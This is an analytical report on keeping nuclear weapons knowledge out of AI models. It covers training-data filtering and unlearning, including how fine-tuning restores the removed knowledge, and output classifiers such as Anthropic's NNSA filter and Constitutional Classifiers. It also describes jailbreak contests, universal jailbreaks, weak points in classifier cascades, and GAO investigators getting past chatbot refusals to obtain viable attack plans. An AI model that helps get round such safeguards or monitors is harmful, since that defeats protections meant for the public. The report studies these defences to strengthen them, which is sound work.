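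An RMU model can seem to contain less knowledge than a filtered one. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, it was initially much worse at predicting medical text, but its performance recovered almost as soon as they began fine-tuning it. At the largest model size, catching up with an unfiltered model took one-thirteenth as many medical tokens for the RMU model as for one trained with word replacement, and about two-thirds as many as for one trained with ordinary document filtering.

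The usual explanation is that unlearning hides knowledge without removing it. Pretraining builds facts into many weights over billions of examples. A short round of unlearning makes a small change that stops the model from using those facts, and a short round of fine-tuning can reverse that change. A model trained on filtered data never learned the facts, so fine-tuning has to teach them. Developers who test models only before fine-tuning can therefore pick the weaker safeguard.

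### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues tried to avoid the need for accurate labels. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a small part of the model for an unwanted subject and removes that part after training.

Suppose the unwanted subject is biology. When the model trains on a document labelled as biology, the training program changes only the reserved weights. For documents clearly about something else, it switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. For documents with uncertain labels, it trains the whole model normally. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology and leaves the rest of what it learned largely intact.

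This method works better than filtering when some labels are missing, because unlabelled biology documents still mostly change the reserved weights. Those weights already encode biology, so adjusting them is the easier way to improve the model's predictions. In the test with English and Spanish stories, the model learned less Spanish than a filtered model whenever some of the Spanish stories lacked labels. Leakage into the rest of the model also fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights, though even the largest of these models is tiny.

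Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same performance on other subjects, the model was worse at biology than one trained on filtered articles. The method used about 6% more computing. When fine-tuned on biology again, the model needed 92 million tokens to match an unfiltered model. An RMU model needed 13 million, and models trained on filtered articles needed 85 million to 92 million, so the method's advantage over filtering was mainly that it preserved other knowledge, rather than that it resisted tampering.

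### Training against the removed documents

The strongest tamper resistance relative to filtering comes from a method that also uses the discarded documents. In *DETER*, published in November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting the most medical of the discarded documents.

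They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Their largest model, with about one billion weights, needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering alone and 2.09 million after DETER, about 20 times as many. At the smallest size, 113 million weights, DETER required only three times as many tokens as document filtering. General ability declined little, though the largest DETER model lost slightly more in biology than the filtered one.

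These results sit awkwardly beside the earlier ones, as the number of tokens needed to restore the missing knowledge varied enormously between experiments:

| Experiment | Model and subject | RMU unlearning | Document filtering | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights, biology | 13 million | 85–92 million | Removable weights: 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | About 1 billion weights, medicine | 0.15 million, applied to a filtered model | 0.10 million | Word filtering: 0.23 million; DETER: 2.09 million |

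The two rows are not directly comparable because the training text, subjects and tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models were also trained on a large amount of educational text on related subjects, so they may have had less left to learn. The 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance are a different measure again, because Deep Ignorance tested exam answers, and a model can get better at predicting the style of medical papers without learning many facts. A single figure for how much retraining a filter can withstand would therefore mean little.

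Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that their figures are small. By a common rule of thumb, 2.09 million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or 15 long books, while ordinary filtering failed after the equivalent of one long book. Every method they tested eventually failed. On medical exam questions, DETER outperformed document filtering throughout the test, but word filtering had caught up with DETER by the end.

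They also found a pitfall in the method. Training programs keep a running record of recent adjustments, which influences the next one. When ordinary training and the reversed steps shared one record, the model appeared to lose far more medical knowledge, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Keeping separate records avoided this problem.

### What does not carry over to nuclear weapons

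None of these experiments reports a score for nuclear weapons knowledge. Chen and colleagues came closest, because their filter targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information. But they tested it with WMDP questions, which cover only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so their results don't show whether the filter caught any nuclear documents.

A nuclear version of Deep Ignorance would first need thousands of labelled papers, something like WMDP's set. Outside developers cannot see the classified guidance for labelling nuclear papers, officials may not reveal which public papers contain secrets, and the NNSA's list of warning signs covers only conversations.

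Under the US rules on compilation, a collection of the most sensitive public papers might itself be classified. DETER would need such a collection for its reversed steps. Selective Gradient Masking would have the model learn from it and then delete the result, so until the developer set the reserved weights to zero, its servers might hold classified matter. Ordinary filtering at least lets a developer throw the documents away. (O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents that their biology filter removed, even though they were already public.)

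Government staff with clearances could filter a developer's training data and return what was left, but the developer could compare the two versions and see what was missing. Removing whole documents on a broad range of nuclear subjects would reveal fairly little, because most of them would be harmless. Removing individual words worked better in the medical experiments, but it would be worse at keeping the government's secrets because it would show the developer exactly which sentences were sensitive.

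Rathi and Radford found that word classifiers trained only on labels for whole documents or sentences did almost as well as those trained on labels for each word. This suggests a compromise. An agency might be willing to label broad groups of documents and leave the developer to train the classifier. The groups would have to be broad enough that the finished classifier did not reveal which details officials worry about.

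Nuclear knowledge is also harder to filter because its peaceful and military uses overlap. The medical experiments tried to remove an entire subject, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Removing all of nuclear physics and engineering might work just as well, but the model would then be of little use at a power station or to a regulator reviewing a reactor. A narrower filter would have to separate weapons physics from reactor physics.

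Even a good filter might reduce a model's ability less in physics than in biology. Many WMDP questions concern laboratory findings about particular viruses, which a model could hardly work out on its own. More of nuclear physics follows from general laws, so a model might infer some of what the filter removed.

To run the missing experiment, a developer could train two versions of the same model, one with nuclear information filtered out of its training data and one without that filter. The NNSA could test both in the secure environment where it has already tested Anthropic's models, then publish only the difference between their scores. That would show whether the filter worked without revealing the questions or answers. The training would not be very expensive at the scale of Deep Ignorance, where a $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs.

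## Can filters on outputs block weapons help and still answer nuclear energy questions?

Filters on a model's outputs can probably block most requests for weapons help and still let the model answer most questions about nuclear energy. The best-tested filters cost little to run and block about one request in 2,000 across all subjects, but that figure does not show how often they block requests from nuclear engineers. Anthropic's published test of its nuclear weapons filter was also small. Determined users can get past the safeguards on leading chatbots, as US government investigators did in 2026 on subjects other than nuclear weapons.

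### Refusals, classifiers and review

Refusal training is part of fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on many requests paired with suitable replies, and the model learns to decline a request for a weapon design but answer one about how a power station works. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. Its weakness is that the same model handles both the conversation and the refusal, so an unusual way of asking can sometimes change the result.

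A jailbreak is an attempt to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude protected only by its own training. It refused 14% of them. The prompts included many of the most effective known attacks, so this version would presumably refuse a much larger share of harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

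Classifiers add a separate check. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it. Checking the answer can prevent both needless blocking and missed weapons help. A question that mentions plutonium may lead to a harmless answer about power sources for space probes, while a vague question may lead to a dangerous answer. The output classifier has to act early, because the company cannot take back text that the user has already read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier that updates its score after every token and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

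After a classifier flags a conversation, software or staff review it with more context, sometimes alongside other flagged conversations. The company can then close an account or report a threat. Careful review is too slow and expensive for every conversation. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chip design, reports that OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which conversations a more thorough model checks. That model sometimes runs in the background so that users do not have to wait.

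Wrongly refusing a question affects the user immediately, while wrongly flagging a conversation only for review may do no more than reduce their privacy slightly. A developer can therefore send many doubtful conversations to review and block only the clearest cases. But by the time a reviewer confirms a problem, the user may already have the answer.

### Building a nuclear classifier without sharing secrets

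The NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet. Its specialists did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find ways that people could misuse the model, for example to develop weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, they worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in such a setting. The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the subject was sensitive.

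The tests led to the NNSA's shareable list of warning signs, which Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned into a classifier. Checking whether the classifier worked was difficult because the NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations.

Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial conversations, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the process.

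The 94.8% detection rate and zero false positives came from this preliminary testing, in which 96.2% of the classifier's labels were correct overall. Anthropic concluded that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the test was not enough to establish that.

### How much the test could show

Anthropic did not publish the number of harmless prompts in the test, but its percentages allow a rough estimate of their share. The classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts and labeled every harmless prompt correctly, so those misses account for all of the 3.8% of labels that were wrong. Concerning prompts therefore made up about 0.038 / 0.052, or 73%, of the test, and harmless prompts made up about 27%.

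The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If there were exactly 300, about 219 would have been concerning and 81 harmless. The classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

By the same rule of thumb as before (three divided by the number of error-free trials), the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 3.7%, at 95% confidence, though it could well be much lower. If the classifier did flag 3.7% of harmless conversations, a test of this size would still produce no false positives about one time in 20.

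The detection rate is uncertain too. Catching 208 of 219 prompts is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

These calculations also depend on real conversations resembling the test prompts, and Anthropic says they do not. The synthetic test prompts were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, whereas real conversations were often ambiguous. Axios reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If the final test prompts were similar to those Anthropic had used to correct earlier mistakes, the scores would overstate how well the classifier works.

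The choice of harmless prompts is especially important when testing a filter. Even a crude filter would let through a question about who built the first reactor. An engineer's question about storing enriched fuel safely is a better test, because it uses much of the vocabulary of weapons work. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI models, found that one guardrail's false positive rate depended mainly on how difficult the harmless requests were. A useful nuclear test would report separate results for schoolchildren, doctors, reactor engineers and people discussing arms control.

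### False alarms among a million conversations

The table shows how many false alarms would come with the 95 correct flags at different false positive rates, using the earlier hypothetical of a million nuclear conversations, 100 of them concerning. Anthropic has not published real totals.

| False positive rate | Concerning conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
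|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | about 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

To show that a filter wrongly flags no more than 0.01% of harmless conversations, a company would need to test it on about 30,000 of them without a single error. That is several hundred times as many as Anthropic appears to have used.

A second check can make a mediocre false positive rate much more tolerable. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and a reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of those, the combined false positive rate is 0.01%. In practice the reviewer would probably do somewhat worse, because the conversations the classifier wrongly flags are harder to judge than average. The reviewer would also dismiss some dangerous conversations.

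Soon after Anthropic began using the nuclear classifier, events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together, and this correctly identified them as harmless. The company has not said how many conversations were wrongly flagged.

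These users may not have noticed anything. Anthropic described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of Claude traffic, which suggests that a flag led to further review and did not automatically block the answer. If so, the false alarms mostly took up Anthropic's computing time. A company that used the same classifier to block answers automatically would have refused to discuss a major news story with some of its users.

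The classifier also worked outside the original test. Some of Anthropic's testers, who did not know that it was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. But Anthropic did not say how many such prompts the classifier missed, and its testers may write differently from someone with a weapons programme.

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members also include Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The forum has a group working on nuclear risks, but outsiders may learn little from it. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* says experts will review the group's material before any public release, because publications on AI and nuclear threats could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it.

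### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published far more about another set of filters, Constitutional Classifiers, which can cover CBRN weapons as a group. Their "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden subjects in plain language. One of Anthropic's examples allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. A nuclear rule could similarly allow an explanation of how a reactor controls its chain reaction and forbid help with designing a weapon.

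A model without refusal training uses the constitution to write thousands of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. Other software translates and rewords them, and contractors supply harmless requests. The developer then trains the classifiers on the results. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the constitution and generate new examples. Sharma and colleagues found that listing the permitted subjects was essential for preventing needless refusals, so a constitution meant to allow nuclear energy questions should list them as permitted.

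The first large test used a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden CBRN questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave, and nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to that model's. The prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power.

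Anthropic then built an improved version to block information on chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of the 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary users rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant difference.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The company pointed out that an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded, whereas someone using a model's instructions in real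 life would have to try them to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it would change them after discovering a weakness.

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they think an unskilled person would need reliable, detailed answers to most of the questions that arise in making a weapon. This seems reasonable. If an occasional success were enough, a 4.4% success rate would offer poor protection, since someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Getting through every stage of a long project would be much harder.

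That measure of success is better suited to assessing misuse than compliance with secrecy law, because a filter could stop a novice from completing a weapon and still release one piece of Restricted Data. The participants who did not get all ten questions answered still extracted some harmful information, and under the Atomic Energy Act a single secret can be enough for an offence if the other conditions are met.

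### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from Anthropic that needs less computing power. It judges an answer together with the question, because the meaning of one can depend on the other. This may also help engineers, since a passage about criticality has a very different meaning when it follows a question about storing fuel safely.

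Checking everything this way with a capable classifier increased the computation needed for the safeguards by half. The researchers therefore tried a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every conversation and passes about 10% to a larger one. A flag from the small classifier doesn't cause a refusal, so the developer can set a low threshold for flagging and accept many false alarms.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which is a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores to make its decision.

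Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack each version with eight CBRN questions. They counted a weakness as serious if a single attack method got more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

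| System | Computing cost compared with the older system | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in added computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. A company would therefore have little reason to reject it as too expensive.

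Refusals fell by about a third, from the 0.073% listed in the table for the older classifiers to 0.05%. Anthropic's announcement gives the drop as 87%, but that figure starts from 0.38%, a rate from the small sample in the original paper. The final system also refused slightly more requests than the cascade did.

The improvement in security is plausible but uncertain. One discovery in 198,000 attempts is a lower rate than 13 in 695,000, but with so few discoveries, luck could explain the difference. By a standard calculation, one discovery is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is higher than the rate measured for the older classifiers. People outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although this took expertise, considerable effort and automated tools. No one had found one for the final system when Anthropic published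 its results.

Getting past the older classifiers often made the model less accurate. Two methods that the researchers examined reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Someone using such methods might therefore get an answer with errors they could not detect. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because the size of the effect varied and attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

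*Exstill* points out that a cascade also has a built-in limit. The stronger classifier receives only what the first check, which uses less compute, passes to it, so it cannot correct the first check's misses. About 94.5% of the Claude traffic in the December trial never reached the stronger classifier.

### What the refusal rate means for nuclear engineers

A refusal rate of 0.05% across all requests could hide a serious problem for a small group of users. If one request in every 1,000 concerned nuclear engineering, a filter could refuse half of those requests and nothing else, and its overall refusal rate would still be 0.05%. The real filter almost certainly does much better, but we can't tell that from the published figure because most of Claude's users ask about other things.

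Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did, which is some reason for concern. Combining the probe with a larger classifier may correct some of these mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues do not give results for nuclear questions, and results in other sciences vary widely. In a biology test in *BioFirewall* (2026), for example, three Claude models refused between 0% and 37.6% of requests to assess harmless genetic sequences.

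According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage of one OpenAI filter checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then checks whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. A nuclear filter that checked for topic first would send every reactor engineer's conversation to the second stage. That would be acceptable if the first stage could not refuse anyone and the second was accurate, but engineers would depend entirely on the second stage to get answers.

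Developers could also give vetted users more freedom. Anthropic released its September 2026 model in two versions with the same weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a verification programme for life scientists and a planned one for cybersecurity. A similar programme could let staff at a reactor company discuss fuel in detail without loosening the filter for everyone else. It would help students less, because they are harder to vet and may have only one question.

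### What system cards say about nuclear tests

A system card describes a new model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards, and is written by the model's developer. The September card contains detailed results on biological and chemical weapons. Biology experts rated the model's help at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. The model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology that included images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The card explains what each test measures and why Anthropic thinks the model cannot replace the rarest specialists.

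The September card has no section on nuclear weapons. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading on radiological and nuclear risks. The summary in the May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 listed tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), but did not mention nuclear weapons.

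The missing section does not prove that nuclear testing stopped, but politics may have disrupted it. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology during what Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) describes as a dispute over how the Pentagon could use the company's AI. Salem (2026) noted in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the nuclear classifier was among the joint projects the order might affect. The order came between the February and May cards, but no public evidence shows that it caused the change.

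Some government testing of Anthropic's models continued after the order. In June, an unnamed US official said the company had worked with intelligence agencies on a test in which its Mythos model found weaknesses in classified government computer systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The report concerns cybersecurity, so it does not show whether the NNSA was still testing for nuclear risks.

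Classification would keep many nuclear results out of a system card. A list of the NNSA's questions would reveal what the agency considers sensitive. Marking the model's answers as right or wrong would be worse, because it could confirm secrets. Even separate scores for different parts of weapons work might show a foreign government where a model could help.

A general statement would reveal much less. The NNSA could let Anthropic say when the agency last tested a model, whether the model's safeguards were on, and whether the agency recommended changes before release. Reporting how the results differed with and without safeguards would be more useful still, because it would show how much of the protection came from the filters. If officials worried that a bad result would encourage someone to steal the unprotected model, they could delay publication until the company had fixed the problem.

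Without such statements, the public can judge biological safeguards far better than nuclear ones. According to the September card, Anthropic protects against known chemical and biological weapons with real-time classifiers, access controls, rewards for finding weaknesses, and rapid responses to new jailbreaks. The card has no corresponding section on whether the nuclear classifier still runs, how much traffic it covers, or whether it can now block an answer.

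### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested four chatbots without telling their developers. The four were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the most widely used platforms. Investigators randomly assigned two to a scenario about an explosive device and two to one about an attack on the electricity grid. None of the scenarios involved nuclear weapons.

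GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four platforms tested produced information that could help someone plan an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them each time. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that it was largely viable.

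This evidence that ordinary chatbot safeguards can fail is strong, partly because the investigators acted like real users and the companies could not prepare. It is weaker evidence about nuclear filters, because Constitutional Classifiers guard against CBRN weapons, which do not include conventional explosives or power cuts. The GAO may therefore have tested mainly refusal training and general monitoring, although its public findings do not show which safeguard failed on which platform.

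According to MeriTalk, the GAO agreed with Anthropic that its tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. The investigators assembled the plans themselves from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. The agency also said that a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information it had obtained.

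All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Anthropic said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail. It also objected that the GAO had not measured uplift, because the agency had not checked what its investigators could have achieved without a chatbot. Google pointed to its ban on dangerous uses and its checks before release. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said the GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones.

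OpenAI gave the most specific reply. It said that ChatGPT had refused many of the requests or offered safer answers, and it asked the GAO to clarify where the details in the plans had come from. OpenAI also identified three responses that broke its policies and said that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had refused the prompts that led to them. This is useful, but it shows only that the newer model refuses those prompts. The GAO's investigators would probably have changed their approach if the first one had failed.

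One company told the GAO that about a third of the agency's more than 300 prompts had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third suggestions of something safer. The GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they were after. The figures imply about 100 refusals in one investigation, far more than an ordinary user would likely receive. A system that judges each conversation separately could count all of those refusals as successes. The company would be much more likely to notice that the same person kept trying if it reviewed the account as a whole.

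## If much of the information is public, what does withholding it achieve?

Withholding public information from a model probably does little to stop a government that wants nuclear weapons. It could do more against a small group without good physicists, but only if the group already had plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and filtering a model does not control access to either. Limits on information may be most useful against devices that scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, because the material they need is far more common.

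### The case against withholding it

The United States tested and used its first nuclear weapons in 1945, so the basic science is more than eighty years old, and much of it is in university textbooks. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and all of them built their first ones without help from AI models. If a student can find an answer in a library, a model's refusal to give it inconveniences the student and may achieve little else.

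Sceptics add that information was never the main barrier. A weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes reactors or enrichment plants that are expensive, employ hundreds of people and are hard to hide. Turning the material into a weapon takes metalworkers, explosives specialists and electrical engineers, who learn much of their craft by practising it alongside others. Neither people nor AI models can easily pass on this tacit knowledge in writing.

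### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested part of this argument. Four countries had nuclear weapons in spring 1964, and officials wondered which would be next. The laboratory wanted to know whether a country with limited resources could design a weapon from open sources alone. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, bases its account on records that are still heavily censored.

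It gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything unclassified but nothing classified, and they could have calculations run on the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, because managers worried that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would reveal when they were on the right track.

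Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, later told them their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the Hiroshima explosion. Nobody built the device, so his estimate was never tested. They could have finished sooner with a simpler design, but chose a more difficult one partly because they found it more interesting.

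This supports the sceptics in two ways. If physicists could produce a credible design from a 1960s library, much of what a chatbot filter would withhold has been available for decades. The project also showed that the design was a small part of the work. One appendix estimated that plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. Running the plants for a year would therefore take around a hundred times as much labour as the design had.

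In 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The published literature has grown enormously since then, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Treaties, alliances and diplomatic pressure explain some of this, so it does not show that information is unimportant, but published information alone is clearly not enough to build a weapon.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what an ordinary person could do. When asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested they would not. The three who took part were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and the laboratory had chosen them for their ability to do independent research. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which Second World War scientists did not. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts,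 and that passing on real understanding was much harder.

### A student's design

John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton University, tried something similar in 1976. He wanted to show that an ordinary student could design a plausible bomb from public information, and so persuade the government to guard plutonium more carefully. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised him but gave him no classified information. Phillips worked from declassified books and reports, his own calculations and telephone calls to companies.

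Dyson gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation. He later wrote that the sketch of the bomb was too rough for anyone to say whether it would explode. But he was frightened by how quickly and easily a twenty-year-old had gathered the information.

Newspapers took up the story, and many reported that Phillips had found secrets, when his point was that there were hardly any left to find. In February 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design, and Phillips told the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The attempted purchase suggests that even a student's summary of public sources can add something of value to them.

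### What compilation adds

The Energy Department still seems to think that a list of public documents can be sensitive. When it released the reports on the Nth Country Experiment, its reviewers removed the entire list of publications that the physicists had used, although every item on it was unclassified. The list would save a weapons programme much of the search by showing which of many thousands of publications had been useful to people who succeeded.

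The law treated the physicists' work similarly. Livermore gave them security clearances before they began because any weapon design they produced would be born secret. The government made much the same argument about compilation when it tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing Morland's article.

Compiling public information means finding the relevant sources, deciding which to believe when they disagree, fitting the pieces together, calculating or guessing whatever is missing, and checking that the result makes sense. This can take an expert months, partly because the pieces may be in different languages or in fields whose specialists rarely read each other's papers. A model trained on most of those papers can suggest connections between them in seconds, and it can look for the rest with a search tool.

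The Livermore physicists produced some nuclear secrets without having access to any. Their work is also a reply to Heidy Khlaaf's objection that a filter serves little purpose if a model never had access to such secrets.

Models are less reliable at the later stages. A model may combine a correct source with a mistaken one and present the result as confidently as if it were correct. Dobson and Selden could catch many of their own errors by doing the calculations, but a user who needs a chatbot to explain basic physics cannot. A model that checks calculations and finds inconsistencies would help that user more than one that only retrieves facts. Developers testing for nuclear risks should therefore measure how well a model catches errors as well as how well it retrieves facts.

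Compilation is a particular problem for anyone who reviews documents one at a time. A collection of 1,000 documents contains about 500,000 possible pairs and 166 million possible groups of three. No agency could review all of those, and a training-data filter that scores each document separately does not check combinations. An output classifier is better suited to the problem because it can assess the finished combination.

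### Can a model infer what a filter removed?

A model might also combine scattered information during training, without being asked. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer a fact that no training document stated. They were interested in cases where a developer removes every explicit mention of something dangerous but leaves hints in other documents.

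In one experiment, researchers gave five large cities meaningless names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements for each. Each statement gave only the distance or direction between the disguised city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement was enough to locate the city, but several distances together were, because each one places the city on a circle around a known place and the circles cross at its position.

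The team then asked the model directly which city each name stood for, without showing it any of the distances or letting it write out any reasoning first. On average it named the right city 56% of the time. It could also answer questions that depended on identifying the city, such as which food was common there.

Four other tasks tested different kinds of hidden fact:

- After training on individual coin flips, models could give some indication of how biased a coin was. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% one with 90% confidence requires at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined many examples.
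- After seeing inputs and outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions, models could write correct definitions for most of them, but they struggled with the more complicated ones.
- When each example came from one of two unnamed functions, models did better than the baseline at identifying the pair, but still did poorly.
- In a logic puzzle that asked for the hidden values of several variables, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

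GPT-4, a stronger model, did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them. But Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences required in situations that mattered for safety. Real training data is also messier than thousands of statements about one hidden city, though they note that its variety could help models as well as hinder them.

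The Paris task also differs in that GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to infer that a new name referred to it. A model trained on filtered data would have to reconstruct a fact that was missing from its training data under any name. The arithmetic task comes closer to this, since models learned to define functions containing large, arbitrary numbers that they had probably seldom seen before. But those functions, such as adding 883 to a number, are much simpler than the design of a weapon.

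Later research has extended the finding but has not tested it on weapons. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they are given later. It also cites work by Betley and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour.

A filter that removes only explicit statements therefore gives weaker protection than its records suggest, because a model could still work out a fact after the developer had deleted every sentence that stated it. Removing a whole subject leaves fewer hints, and those that remained did not seem to help the small filtered models in Deep Ignorance much. A larger model might infer more from them, especially in physics.

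Developers can check for this by questioning the finished model about facts they removed. If it answers correctly more often than chance, either the filter missed some documents or the model inferred the answers, and both are problems. Current models also have an easier way to infer removed facts than the one Treutlein and colleagues studied, because they can reason in writing and search for documents while they answer. With closed models, developers can at least run a classifier on the written reasoning and searches.

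### How researchers measure uplift

Evidence that a model can produce dangerous information does not show that the model helps anyone. Measuring uplift, the difference the model makes, requires a comparison with people who do not have it. The GAO's covert tests of chatbots had no such comparison group.

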